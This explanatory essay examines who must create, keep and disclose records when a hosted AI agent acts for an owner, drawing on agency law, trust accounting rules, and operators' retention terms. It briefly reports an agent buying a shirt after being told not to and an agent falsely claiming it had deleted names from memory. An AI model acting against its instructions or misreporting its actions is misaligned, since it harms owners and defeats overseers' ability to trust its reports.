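# Record-keeping duties when a hosted AI agent acts for someone else

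## Who is involved when one company runs an AI agent for someone else, and what records exist?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a person and then chooses and carries out the steps itself. It can open web pages, fill in forms, send messages and pay for things. Many people and firms use agents that run on another company's computers, so that company holds most of the evidence of what instructions the agent received and what it did. But the consequences fall on others, either the person who gave the instructions or a shop or bank that never chose the agent. Record-keeping duties are the legal rules about who must create, keep and hand over this evidence.

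Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a hypothetical dispute. A shopper asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. When the shopper challenges the charge, the shop can produce the order placed through the shopper's account, the company running the agent the instruction not to buy, and the payment service the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

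The shop had no reason to refuse the order. The shopper may have connected the agent to the account weeks earlier, when the agent's software obtained an access token that it presents in place of a password. The token still permits checkout. The company that runs the agent doesn't pass the limit on today's task to the shop, so the shop finds the token valid and sells the shirt. An investigator might trace the charge back to the agent's session by matching times and account numbers, but that wouldn't show whether the shopper allowed a purchase. Luitel points out that the same thing can happen when an agent moves $40,000 or requests a prescription refill. Some new payment protocols address this by attaching a signed authorisation to a purchase. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill of July 2026, would require operators to log actions in real time.

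The shopper here is the owner, meaning the person or firm the agent acts for. Agency law (the law on people who act for others) calls the owner the principal. The operator is the company that runs the agent on its own systems. The model developer trained the language model inside the agent. The shop and the payment service are counterparties, the outsiders the agent deals with on the owner's behalf.

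The company that runs an agent (the operator) sometimes also develops the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude, but often these are different companies. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe a market in which agent sellers largely use models from outside providers or adapt open-source ones. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, divide the chain further, into model trainer, model host, agent developer, user and third party, and argue that none of these parties alone fits the legal role of agent. That may well be right about blame, but the question of records is simpler because the operator holds most of the files.

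What each party can see depends on its place in the chain. The owner sees the chat and whatever the agent reports back. The operator also sees its own standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), every tool call the agent made and each result. A separate model developer sees only the text that goes into and comes out of the model, and may not keep it for long. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data*, what other firms' software sends to the company's models is deleted within 30 days, unless a legal duty, a policy violation or a special agreement changes the period. The counterparty sees a valid login and an order. With the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's current agent for web tasks, the owner signs in to a website once and stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. A shop may therefore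 be unable to tell where one task ends and the next begins.

### The kinds of record

Fully reconstructing the shirt purchase would require seven kinds of record, including an authority record and an action log. The authority record is evidence of what the owner allowed the agent to do, including any limits and any later withdrawal of permission. The action log is a time-stamped record of what the agent did, including the tools it called, the data it sent and the outcome.

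| Record | Who normally creates it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The owner writes it and the operator stores it | The owner, by deleting the chat; the operator, when its retention period ends |
| Authority record | The owner chooses; the operator and the counterparty each store a part | The owner can revoke the permission; the operator and the counterparty control their own files |
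| Action log | The operator | The operator, and often the owner, where the log belongs to a chat |
| Model and settings in force | The operator, with the model developer for the model itself | The operator and the model developer |
| Reasoning text | The model produces it; the operator or the model developer stores it, if anyone does | Whoever stores it |
| Human approval | The owner gives it and the operator stores it | Usually the owner, along with the chat |
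| Outcome (order, charge, delivery) | The counterparty | The counterparty |

The authority record is the weakest because usually nobody writes it down as one document. In the ChatGPT cloud browser, the owner's permissions are split between the settings, which contain a general rule for visiting new websites and exceptions for particular sites, and the chat, which contains the instruction. OpenAI treats access to a site as separate from approval of a consequential action, and designed the browser to ask for confirmation in the chat before it makes a payment. If a purchase is disputed, the chat should include that request and the owner's answer, but if the browser failed to ask, the owner can point only to the original instruction. The same help page explains how to change the settings but mentions no history of earlier ones, which a dispute over a past purchase might well depend on.

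Records of the model and its settings help show whether a company caused a problem by accident or by choice. For example, the operator's system prompt may have pushed the agent to complete purchases, or the operator may have tested it badly. Cheong and colleagues note that without internal logs or the developer's prompts, an outsider can hardly tell insufficient testing from a risk the company knew about or a trade-off it made on purpose. They also observe that companies built their existing telemetry (automatic reporting of how software runs) for debugging, not legal accountability.

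Many models write reasoning text, a running commentary, before they act. Google (2026), in the privacy notice for its Gemini apps, lists "model thinking steps" among the data it collects, while Anthropic leaves such text out of the transcripts it gives to customers. Reasoning text is probably less valuable than a record of the agent's actions, because the research that Cheong and colleagues review found that a model can write a plausible rationale that has little to do with how it reached its answer. An agent's later account of its conduct is no more reliable. In one case they cite, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, but it had only removed them from a stored file, and they were still present in the session. Someone who wants to know whether an agent placed an order should look at the call to the shop's checkout, and then at the shop's own record.

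### Creating, keeping and disclosing

"Logging" combines three separate duties: creating a record, keeping it, and disclosing it to someone who asks. Under operators' current terms, one of these duties can easily exist without the others.

Whether a record is created can depend on a setting. Anthropic's business customers retrieve records through the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, warns that transcripts of agent sessions on employees' own machines exist only for periods when the API was turned on, and that nobody can fill the gaps later. Anthropic also added its agents to the API after its chats, and its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the addition as closing a gap.

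Companies keep records of agent activity for very different lengths of time. OpenAI gives business customers a log whose existing entries can't be edited, but keeps it for only 30 days, according to its *Compliance API documentation*. Customers who want to keep the log longer must download it continuously. The chats themselves stay until someone deletes them, unless an Enterprise customer sets a shorter period, which must be at least 90 days, so a chat can easily outlast the log of what the agent did. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the company keeps transcripts of sessions on a user's machine for six years by default, but has no default period for sessions in its own cloud. If a cloud session began from a chat, its transcript is deleted with that chat. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, stores the transcripts of its cloud agents, offers no self-service way to delete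 them and has published no limit on how long it keeps them, according to staff in *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a thread on its forum. These differences follow no obvious principle, but the terms are vaguest for cloud sessions, where the owner is least likely to have a copy.

The owner can also destroy the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, when a user deletes a saved chat, it disappears from the account immediately and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless security or legal obligations require longer. Support staff cannot restore it. A shopper who deletes the chat in the week after the shirt arrives may therefore lose the best proof of the words "do not buy".

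Even an operator that creates and keeps every record may not disclose all of them. OpenAI's earlier agent product, since withdrawn, kept screenshots of the agent's browser in the user's chat history. The compliance logs available to business customers included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. The company's newer agents for business teams have a much fuller export. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists the start, completion or failure of each run, the agent's messages, its requests to connected apps, its use of memory, and every agent's configuration, including each change to it. The earlier omission was therefore probably a product decision more than a technical limit.

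Anthropic's transcripts contain the user's prompts, the agent's replies, and the tool calls with their results. They omit images, such as a screenshot of a checkout page. By default, Anthropic cuts long tool inputs and outputs at 10,000 bytes, though the customer can request a limit about 100 times higher. For sessions on a user's machine, Anthropic names the model behind each verified reply but withholds the system prompt. Its documented fields for cloud sessions do not include the model.

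Access to these records depends on the contract. OpenAI offers its compliance logs only to Enterprise and Edu customers. Under Anthropic's *Compliance API*, Enterprise customers can retrieve content, while a firm with only a standalone developer account gets a feed of events. The simpler download described in Anthropic's *Access audit logs* covers the past 180 days and omits chat titles and content. All of these channels are for the paying customer, so a shop that wants to know whether the agent had permission cannot use them.

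### Three set-ups

How much the gaps matter depends on who the owner is. A consumer uses a hosted agent on the operator's standard terms, and can usually read the chat, change the permissions and delete the history. Google says its Gemini apps delete activity after 18 months unless the user changes the setting. The consumer can therefore destroy records easily, but has few ways to obtain the ones the operator keeps for itself.

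A regulated firm, such as a brokerage, may use a hosted agent in its work for clients. The firm is then the owner in its dealings with the operator, but the money belongs to clients who have no account with the operator and may not know its name. The firm usually has its own record-keeping duties, and Anthropic leaves it to the customer's legal and compliance staff to judge whether the Compliance API satisfies them.

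The firm becomes an operator itself if it builds an agent for its clients on rented infrastructure, such as Anthropic's Managed Agents service. It can archive a session, which preserves the history, or delete it, which permanently removes the record, the events and the isolated computer on which the agent worked, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. The retention period that a firm sets for its ordinary Claude chats does not apply to these sessions, according to Anthropic's *Custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. The firm's engineers can therefore delete what may be a client's only evidence whenever the session is idle.

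When the owner hosts the agent personally, no hosting company can supply or withhold the log. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, stores transcripts in plain text on the user's machine for 30 days unless the user changes the period. But plain-text files are easy to edit, so a counterparty has little reason to accept them as proof. If the model runs remotely, its developer may briefly hold a second copy, and Anthropic's *Can you delete data that I sent via API?* rules out deletion on request for paying API customers. That copy covers only what passed through the model, so it may not show what then happened on the owner's machine.

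### The question for the law

The law had rules for people who hold other people's records long before software existed. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or an agent in the legal sense, must by law act in another person's interest. An accounting is a fiduciary's statement of what came in, what went out and what remains, and the recipient can challenge it item by item. If a trustee causes a loss or cannot explain a gap, a court can order a surcharge, which the trustee must pay personally. US broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, follow books-and-records rules on which records they must make, keep and produce, chiefly Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In ordinary litigation, a court may draw an adverse inference, which means it assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have kept it.

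None of these rules was written with AI agents in mind. When an agent runs on one company's systems and acts for someone else, who must create the record of its authority and actions, who must keep that record and for how long, and who must show it to whom? Do the answers differ for the shopper, the brokerage and the owner with an agent on a laptop?

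## Does agency law already oblige the operator to account to the owner?

Agency law, which is mostly judge-made, requires people who act for others to keep accounts. A legal agent, unlike an AI agent, which is software, is a person or company that has agreed to act for someone else (the principal) and therefore owes the principal duties. If the operator counts in law as the owner's agent, it already owes the owner information and accounts, without new legislation.

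### The duties to inform and to account

American courts usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Judges need not follow it, but DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, credits the Institute's three Restatements with drawing the states' rules together. Section 1.01 defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when a principal shows that it wants another person to act on its behalf and under its control, and that person agrees (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006).

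Two other sections of the Restatement concern records. Under § 8.11, a legal agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or if they matter to the agent's work. It need not share a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else. Under § 8.12, a legal agent must not make the principal's property look like its own or mix it with anyone else's. It must also keep accounts of the money and other property it receives or pays out for the principal, and present those accounts to the principal. The parties can change any of the § 8.12 duties by agreement.

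If an operator owed these duties to the shopper whose AI agent bought a shirt against instructions, its accounts would have to include the payment, and it would have to tell the shopper about the order. But neither section requires a log of every page the AI agent opened or sets a period for keeping records. An AI agent that only reads and drafts might never do anything that belongs in an account. The information duty in § 8.11 is broader, and the words "should know" help the owner a little, since an operator can hardly argue that it had no reason to know what its own software was doing. But § 8.11 is a duty to pass on facts, and an operator that never recorded a tool call may have few to pass on.

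Courts have enforced the accounting duty in ordinary businesses. Arkansas courts applied an earlier version to an employee who ran a store, holding that the employee had to keep accurate records and bore the burden of proof. The Nebraska Supreme Court repeated the rule in 1986 in *Walker Land and Cattle Co. v. Daub* (Justia), with the qualification "unless otherwise agreed". In 1937, the same court had held that an agent who admits receiving the principal's money must show what became of it. That rule would give owners strong protection where the operator held their money, for example if it gave its AI agent a prepaid balance to spend. Usually, though, the shop charges the owner's card and the operator never has the funds.

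Some states have written the duty into their statutes on powers of attorney, the documents that authorise someone to handle another person's affairs. Florida Statutes' *Agent's duties* (2025) and Maine Revised Statutes' *Agent's duties* (2025) both require the holder of the power to record all receipts, disbursements and transactions made for the principal. "Transactions" covers more than money received or paid out. Florida's duty applies whatever the power of attorney says, but in Maine the document can remove it. Florida also requires an inventory each time the holder opens the principal's safe-deposit box. This is the closest requirement in either statute to an access log, because it applies even if the holder takes nothing from the box.

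In Florida and Maine, unless the power of attorney provides otherwise, the holder must show these records on request only to the principal, a guardian, another fiduciary acting for the principal, a government agency that protects the principal's welfare and, after the principal's death, the personal representative or successor of the estate. Maine adds conservators, and a court in either state can order disclosure. Shops and banks cannot demand the records. The holder has 60 days to comply in Florida and 30 in Maine, and can double that by explaining the delay in writing.

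These statutes will rarely bind an operator. Another section of the Florida law allows only adults and financial institutions with trust powers to hold a power of attorney, so an ordinary AI company wouldn't qualify. The statutes do bind a person who holds a power of attorney and uses an AI agent to exercise it. A daughter in Florida who pays her father's bills through a hosted agent must have a record of each payment, whatever the operator keeps. If the operator deletes its log after 30 days, as OpenAI does with its compliance log, she needs her own copy.

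### A principal's right to the agent's files

English courts have dealt more directly with files held by the agent. In *Yasuda Fire and Marine Insurance Company Europe Ltd v Orion Marine Insurance*, which the High Court decided in October 1994, an insurer claimed access to the records of its former underwriting agents, two associated companies that had written insurance on its behalf. The companies stopped taking on new business at the end of 1991 but continued to manage the existing risks. Colman (1995), the judge in the case, said the contracts allowed the insurer to inspect and copy the records but made them the agents' property.

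The court held that the insurer didn't need the clause, because a principal's right to inspect and copy its agent's records, on paper or on a computer, came from the agency itself. It also held that the duty to provide accounts outlasted the contract. Both holdings would help an owner who has closed an account with an operator, because the operator couldn't refuse access to the logs on the grounds that they belonged to it or that the customer had left.

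In Fairstar v Adkins (2013), the Court of Appeal ordered disclosure of e-mails that Philip Adkins had sent and received for Fairstar, a shipping company, as its chief executive. The e-mails were on a personal computer, and Fairstar asked for access after his appointment had ended, as SCL's *Access to E-mails* (2013) describes. The trial judge had considered whether anyone can own the content of an e-mail. According to The IPKat (2013), a blog on intellectual property law, the appeal judges thought this was the wrong question for a dispute between a principal and its former agent. A principal can require its agent to produce documents about the principal's affairs, and the same rules apply in principle to computer files that can be displayed or printed.

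The right to an account can survive the principal's death. In Khouj v Acropolis, two companies had made investments and payments for a person who later died. According to Law Journals, the court concluded that the companies had to account and provide records for the assets they had handled as agents or fiduciaries, and that the end of the agency would not have released them.

For AI agents, the harder problem is to decide which files concern the owner's affairs. Murrin and Ludlam discuss a Commercial Court case in which an agent relied on an older rule about the papers that a professional produces while working for a client. The court refused to extend that rule to agents. It held that they must hand over copies of documents that record transactions they carried out as agents, even if those documents are mixed with other principals' records. By that reasoning, an operator would have to extract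 one customer's tool calls from a log that covers thousands of customers. The system prompt and the results of the operator's own safety tests are probably different, because they record how the operator built its product rather than what it did for this customer. The owner might still want to see them to find out why a purchase went wrong.

English law also penalises poor records. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Outline answers to essay questions*, an agent who can't produce proper accounts puts its own funds at risk, because the law presumes against an agent who can't prove which money is its own. But all of this applies only if there is an agency. Arcari (2013), in *Email*, warned after Fairstar that there may not always be one, and advised businesses to write the right of access into their contracts. That is sound advice for a firm that can negotiate with its operator,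 but a consumer who clicks "accept" can't follow it.

### Is the operator a legal agent?

A machine or computer program cannot legally be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary, according to Kleinberger's textbook on agency (2011). Under the Restatement, only persons, including companies, can be agents. The obvious candidate is therefore the operator, which has agreed to provide the service and whose systems carry out the task.

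The operator fits parts of the definition of an agent well. A legal agent can change the principal's legal position towards outsiders, and an AI agent, unlike a search engine, does that when it signs in as the owner and orders a shirt. The operator also assents to something when it accepts the customer and the task, though it will say that it agreed only to supply software.

Control is a harder question. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015), written by the Reporter who drafted the Restatement, discusses Johnson v. Priceline.com (2013), a US federal appeals case in which Priceline's position was quite close to that of an AI shopping agent. Priceline let travellers bid for a hotel room after choosing the dates, the area and a minimum star rating. It accepted a bid only if it could get a room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the customer. Some customers sued, arguing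 that Priceline was their travel agent and that an agent can't take a secret profit.

The customers lost because they had no control once they had placed the bid. They couldn't change how Priceline found the room or what it paid, and the transaction was nearly instantaneous, which left no time to give instructions. Setting limits in advance didn't help them, because restricting a service provider's choices isn't the same as controlling it.

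An AI agent that works for half an hour, asks before it pays, and lets the owner correct it, change its task or stop it partway through looks much more like an agency relationship than Priceline did. One that completes a purchase seconds after a single prompt looks more like Priceline. Oddly, the same operator could therefore be a legal agent for one task and not for the next. There is some precedent for this. According to DeMott, a stockbroker who merely executes a client's orders owes an agent's duties from the time the client places an order until it is executed.

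Even in the longer task, the operator writes the system prompt, chooses the model and decides which requests to refuse, and the owner can't give it orders about any of these. A court could take that as evidence that the owner is using a product. But the relevant control is over the task. Clients don't control how a brokerage trains its staff, and the brokerage is still their agent when it trades for them. The owner of a slow, interruptible AI agent has a reasonable case that they control the task.

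Operators will probably disclaim agency in their terms of service, but under § 1.02 of the Restatement, the parties' label doesn't decide whether an agency exists. DeMott adds that a disclaimer cannot remove the fiduciary duties if the agreement as a whole creates an agency. Some courts give disclaimers more weight. In New Millennium v. United Healthcare, a federal appeals court applying Minnesota law relied partly on a disclaimer when it found no agency, but it also noted that the supposed principal had no control over the supposed agent.

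A narrower clause that removes only a particular duty is a greater threat to the owner's records. In Reale v. Sotheby's, one of several auction cases that DeMott analyses, a collector consigned coins for sale and claimed to have told the auction house not to involve a particular expert. It consulted the expert anyway. Nobody disputed that Sotheby's was the collector's agent, but the court held that it had no duty to obey the instruction or even to tell the collector, because the contract gave it "complete discretion" over consulting experts.

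An operator could draft its terms in the same way, reserving the right to decide what it logs and when it deletes those logs. The law protects the owner's right to loyalty better than the right to accounts. Under § 8.06, a principal's consent to disloyal conduct is valid only if the principal knows the material facts and agrees to a specific act, or to a type of act that could reasonably be expected. § 8.12 lets the parties waive the duty to account without meeting these conditions. The common-law duty therefore gives a consumer little protection, because the operator can remove it in its standard terms.

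### Rules that attribute the act but require no log

Agency law makes records important even where it doesn't require them. Under § 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wants it to act that way. Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services that cost $100 and $75. Nobody mentioned price, but the urgency probably put the choice within the assistant's authority. To judge a similar choice by an AI agent, a court would need the words of the instruction and a record of what the agent could see when it acted.

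The shop may still have a claim against the shopper. Under § 2.03, a principal can be liable on a deal it forbade if the other side reasonably believed that the agent had authority and that belief goes back to something the principal did. The shopper connected the AI agent to the shopping account, so a court could well find that last condition met. The shopper would then owe the shop for the shirt and would have to recover the money from the operator. If the operator is a legal agent, it must obey lawful instructions under § 8.09. The instruction "do not buy" would decide that second dispute, and the record of it is in the operator's files.

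Two US statutes on electronic commerce reach a similar result without requiring a legal agent. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), and Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000. Both use "electronic agent" to mean a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, which is in effect a tool. Under UETA, such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it, and an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone can prove this by any means, including evidence that a security procedure worked. Under E-SIGN, a court cannot reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

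Neither act requires anyone to log what the program did. Their record-keeping provisions only let people keep electronic copies of records that another law already requires. UETA also lets a person avoid the effect of some mistakes made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the program gave no chance to correct them, but this doesn't help a shopper whose own AI agent made the mistake.

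California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar argument after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and the tribunal rejected the argument. AB 316 contains no record-keeping duty, but it leaves defendants free to dispute causation or foreseeability and to argue that someone else shares the fault. A good log makes those arguments much easier for an operator to make. It would also help the owner, who has also "used" the system and may well be the defendant, but the owner must first get the log from the operator.

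On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, addressed the question of who acts in a case about computer access. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California statute. A lower court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts, but the appeals court lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court as saying it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity.

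The judges' description of the technology matters for records. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes their explanation that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The connection to Amazon therefore comes from the user's computer, while the screenshots and instructions pass through Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) treats this set-up as important to the outcome and advises operators to avoid connecting to other companies' sites directly from their own servers. A browser that runs entirely in the operator's cloud connects in that way, so its operator can't safely rely on the ruling.

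The decision may also not be final. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings, and according to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full court for a rehearing on August 18. The decision concerns access to computers, so it doesn't settle whether Perplexity owes its users an agent's duties. It could be read as treating the assistant as the user's tool, which would count against agency, but it is also compatible with agency, because agency law treats an authorised agent's acts as the principal's. On either reading, a shop with a complaint will take it to the user, who then depends on the operator for evidence.

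### Does agency law fit at all?

Desai and Riedl think that applying agency law directly to AI agents is a mistake, because software can't consent to a relationship and isn't deterred by the lawsuits and lost pay that discourage misconduct by human agents. They instead use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design against. They think software could be better than people at keeping the principal informed, since a human agent has many opportunities to conceal things, while a developer can build a program that reports what it does and has little room to disobey.

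Their objection is convincing for the software but not for the company that operates it, because a company can consent and can certainly fear a lawsuit. The operator also decides whether the program reports to the owner or only to the operator's engineers. Desai and Riedl expect terms of service to govern most AI agents, and they think the imbalance of power between software companies and their users is a good place to look for ways to limit harm. The auction cases also give reason to worry about that imbalance.

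Cheong and colleagues make a different objection, that no single party in the chain behind an AI agent fits the role. Agency law already has rules for some chains of this kind. Under § 3.15 of the Restatement, a legal agent with authority to do so can appoint a subagent to do part of the work. The first agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and the subagent is also the principal's agent. If a brokerage uses a hosted AI agent for client trades, the operator might be the brokerage's subagent, which would give clients a direct claim against a company they have never dealt with.

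A model developer is less likely to count as a subagent, because it usually sells text generation to the operator and has agreed to nothing on the owner's behalf. That may not matter much for the duty to account, since the owner needs one company with that duty and the operator has most of the files. The objection is strongest where the owner runs the AI agent on a laptop, because the owner is then carrying out the task with a tool and nobody else has agreed to act.

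An August 2026 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposes a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers. Such a duty would help an owner whose AI agent favours shops that pay the operator. It wouldn't necessarily require the operator to keep records, because the Restatement treats loyalty separately from the duties to inform and to account. Without a log, the owner would struggle to prove the favouritism. Trustees, by contrast, owe loyalty together with a stricter duty to account.

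## What must a trustee record and report, and what happens when the books are missing?

A trust usually begins when one person, the settlor, hands property to a trustee to manage for other people, the beneficiaries. The trustee becomes the legal owner but may use the property only for them. The beneficiaries often can't see what the trustee is doing, much like someone who relies on a hosted AI agent. Trust law therefore requires the trustee to keep records, report from them, and bear the consequences if they are missing.

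### What the trustee must keep and send

Many of the American rules come from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute that most states have adopted with changes. Under § 810, a trustee must keep adequate records of the administration of the trust and keep trust property separate from the trustee's own. Where feasible, the trust's interest must also appear in the records of an outside party, such as a bank or brokerage. The Code treats the trustee's internal books as insufficient for this because of the serious risk of mistake or theft, even when the trustee has told the beneficiaries about the property. The Illinois General Assembly's *Recordkeeping and identification of trust property* applies the outside-record rule only to trustees that banking regulators don't supervise, presumably because bank examiners already check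 the others.

The Code doesn't define "adequate". In *Wylie v. Bushnell* (1917), the Illinois Supreme Court required regular and accurate accounts for the whole of the trusteeship, open to inspection at all times. *Helping Trustees Avoid Liability*, a guide from the law firm Faegre Drinker, advises trustees to record what they received and from where, what they paid and to whom, what remains and where it is, and how they reached investment decisions. Section 805 limits how elaborate these records should be, because it allows a trustee to incur only costs that are reasonable for the size and purposes of the trust. A fund of $5 million justifies more bookkeeping than a fund of $5,000, and presumably an AI agent that manages a company's payments justifies more than one that buys shirts.

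Reporting is a separate duty. Under § 813 of the Uniform Trust Code, the trustee must keep the main beneficiaries reasonably informed, including about the material facts they need to protect their interests. At least once a year, and again when the trust ends, the trustee must send a report to the people who receive or may receive distributions, and to other beneficiaries who ask. The report covers the trust's assets and liabilities, money received and paid out, and the trustee's pay. The drafters wrote "report" instead of "accounting" so that nobody would insist on a particular format. They thought tax returns and monthly brokerage statements might be enough if complete and clear.

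The trustee must also answer a beneficiary's request for information promptly, unless that would be unreasonable. A beneficiary who asks for the trust instrument, the document that contains the terms, is entitled to all of it. Under an older model law, beneficiaries could get only the parts that affected their own interest, but the drafters wanted them to judge for themselves what was relevant. Occasionally a trustee has to notify beneficiaries before acting. They may need a chance to object before the trustee sells land or a share in a family business, for example, because these are difficult to value or replace.

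The trust instrument can override most of these rules, but § 105 lists some that it can't. A settlor can waive annual reports but can't excuse the trustee from acting in good faith or from answering a beneficiary's request for reports and other information reasonably related to the administration of an irrevocable trust. The duty to keep records isn't on the list, so a settlor can apparently relax it, though the trustee remains accountable and would struggle to answer requests without records.

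This protection is weaker in practice than it looks, because a 2004 amendment made the limits on waiving information optional for the states. In the Utah Legislature's *Duty to inform and report* (2025), the duty to keep beneficiaries informed applies "except to the extent the terms of the trust provide otherwise". Still, under the original text, beneficiaries of an irrevocable trust have a right to information that a standard-form clause can't delete, while a legal agent's ordinary duty to account gives no such right.

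Judge-made trust law imposes similar duties. Under § 83 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the American Law Institute's summary of trust law, a trustee must keep clear, complete and accurate books and provide reports or accountings at reasonable intervals on request.

### An accounting in numbers

A court that takes an accounting starts with everything the trustee received and makes the trustee answerable for the total. It then gives credit for each payment the trustee proves. The trustee should have the remaining balance in hand. Suppose a trustee starts with $100,000, receives $6,000 in rent and interest, and pays out $13,000, but can prove only $9,000 of those payments. The trustee should have $97,000 but has only $93,000, and is answerable for the $4,000 difference.

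| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Property held at the start | $100,000 |
| Money received | + $6,000 |
| Total the trustee must answer for | $106,000 |
| Payments proved | − $9,000 |
| Balance the trustee owes | $97,000 |
| Balance actually in hand | $93,000 |
| Shortfall | $4,000 |

The court can therefore surcharge the trustee $4,000, though the money may well have gone to a roofer who did honest work. The trustee can still prove this with other evidence, such as the roofer's invoice and bank statement. If that evidence accounts for $2,500, the surcharge falls to $1,500.

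In one contested accounting, the trustee had to prove both the amount of each charge and its proper purpose, according to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson. The trust paid for expenses that arose from the beneficiary's disabilities. The trustee had spent trust money on the beneficiary's rent and her mother's car, and the court upheld a surcharge because these were ordinary living expenses. In the worked example, if $1,000 of the proved payments had gone on something the trust didn't allow, the court would strike out that credit as well, and the trustee would owe another $1,000.

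This second kind of proof depends on the trust instrument, which serves a trustee much as an authority record serves an AI agent. If the shopper in the earlier example had put $200 in a balance that the operator held, the operator could easily prove that $28 went to the shop. It would still have to prove that the shopper allowed the purchase, and it would fail because of the words "do not buy".

The burden of proof is different in a dispute about poor judgment. If a trustee has full records of buying a bad investment, there is no gap to explain, and a beneficiary who wants a surcharge must prove the duty, the breach and the resulting loss. In a 2009 decision, the New York courts likewise required objectors to show that the trustee had failed to act prudently. Under § 1003 of the Code, a trustee who has committed no breach isn't liable merely because the property lost value. By analogy, an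 operator would have to explain an unrecorded charge, but an owner who complained that the AI agent had booked a needlessly expensive flight would have to prove that the choice was careless.

### When the records are missing

Courts have been strict with trustees who can't produce their books, even when nobody proved dishonesty. In *Traub v. Traub*, a 1961 Florida case, the trustee claimed credit for work on trust land and testified that a hurricane had destroyed the records of who did it and what they received. He and some of the workers offered estimates, but none of them had records or remembered specific amounts. He also owned the land next door, and nobody could say clearly which work was done on which property. The court rejected the estimates and quoted an older rule that a trustee who "loses his accounts" must "bear any resulting damage".

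In *Richards v. Barry* (1968), a trustee had run a farm for the trust, and the accounts didn't show clearly who had received certain payments or why. The lower court let the payments stand because the trustee had acted in good faith and the farm had made no loss. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both reasons, saying that a trustee handles other people's money and must always be able to account for it in full.

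The rule is still in use. In *In re Rolf H. Brennemann Testamentary Trust* (2014), the Nebraska Supreme Court repeated that it resolves all doubts about the administration of a trust against a trustee who fails to keep proper records. It added that a trustee who has to produce an accounting must prove that it is complete and accurate if someone questions it. The Restatement passage quoted in ACTEC Foundation's *Addressing Incomplete or Lost Records During Fiduciary Administration* makes the trustee liable for any loss or expense that the poor records cause, but provides only that a court "may" resolve doubts against the trustee.

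In a 2008 New York case, a fiduciary offered no proof to support his account, so the court gave great weight to the challenger's evidence and held that it would resolve missing information against the fiduciary. An owner whose operator had deleted its log could build an account from bank statements and order confirmations, and the operator would have to disprove it. But the New York challenger had spent $16,427.06 on legal fees and expenses by the time of the decision, and few people would do this over a purchase as small as a shirt.

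The burden falls on the trustee partly because the trustee made the payments, chose what to write down and kept the files, and so can prove what happened far more easily than anyone else. It also gives trustees a reason to keep records before any dispute starts. If missing records hurt the beneficiary instead, a trustee who had stolen money would do best to destroy them, and an honest but lazy trustee would lose nothing by keeping none. In 2017, the New York courts gave essentially this explanation when they held that any other rule would "license fiduciaries to insulate themselves from inquiry" by disposing of records, whether through negligence or on purpose.

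Both reasons apply quite well to an operator. The operator writes the software that creates the action log, decides how long to keep the log, and could delete an embarrassing one as easily as a trustee could destroy a ledger. The reasons apply less well to the chat, because the owner can often delete it, and it would be unreasonable to assume the worst about an operator when the owner erased the evidence. A sensible version of the rule would resolve doubts against the operator only when the missing records were ones it had the power to keep.

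The rule also applies only after the claimant has established that a fiduciary relationship exists, which an operator can dispute, as the previous section explained. A presumption also may not establish how much the trustee owes. In a 2011 New York case in which the complaints included inadequate records, the courts didn't discuss some of the objections because the evidence couldn't support a surcharge amount, even assuming the trustee had breached a duty.

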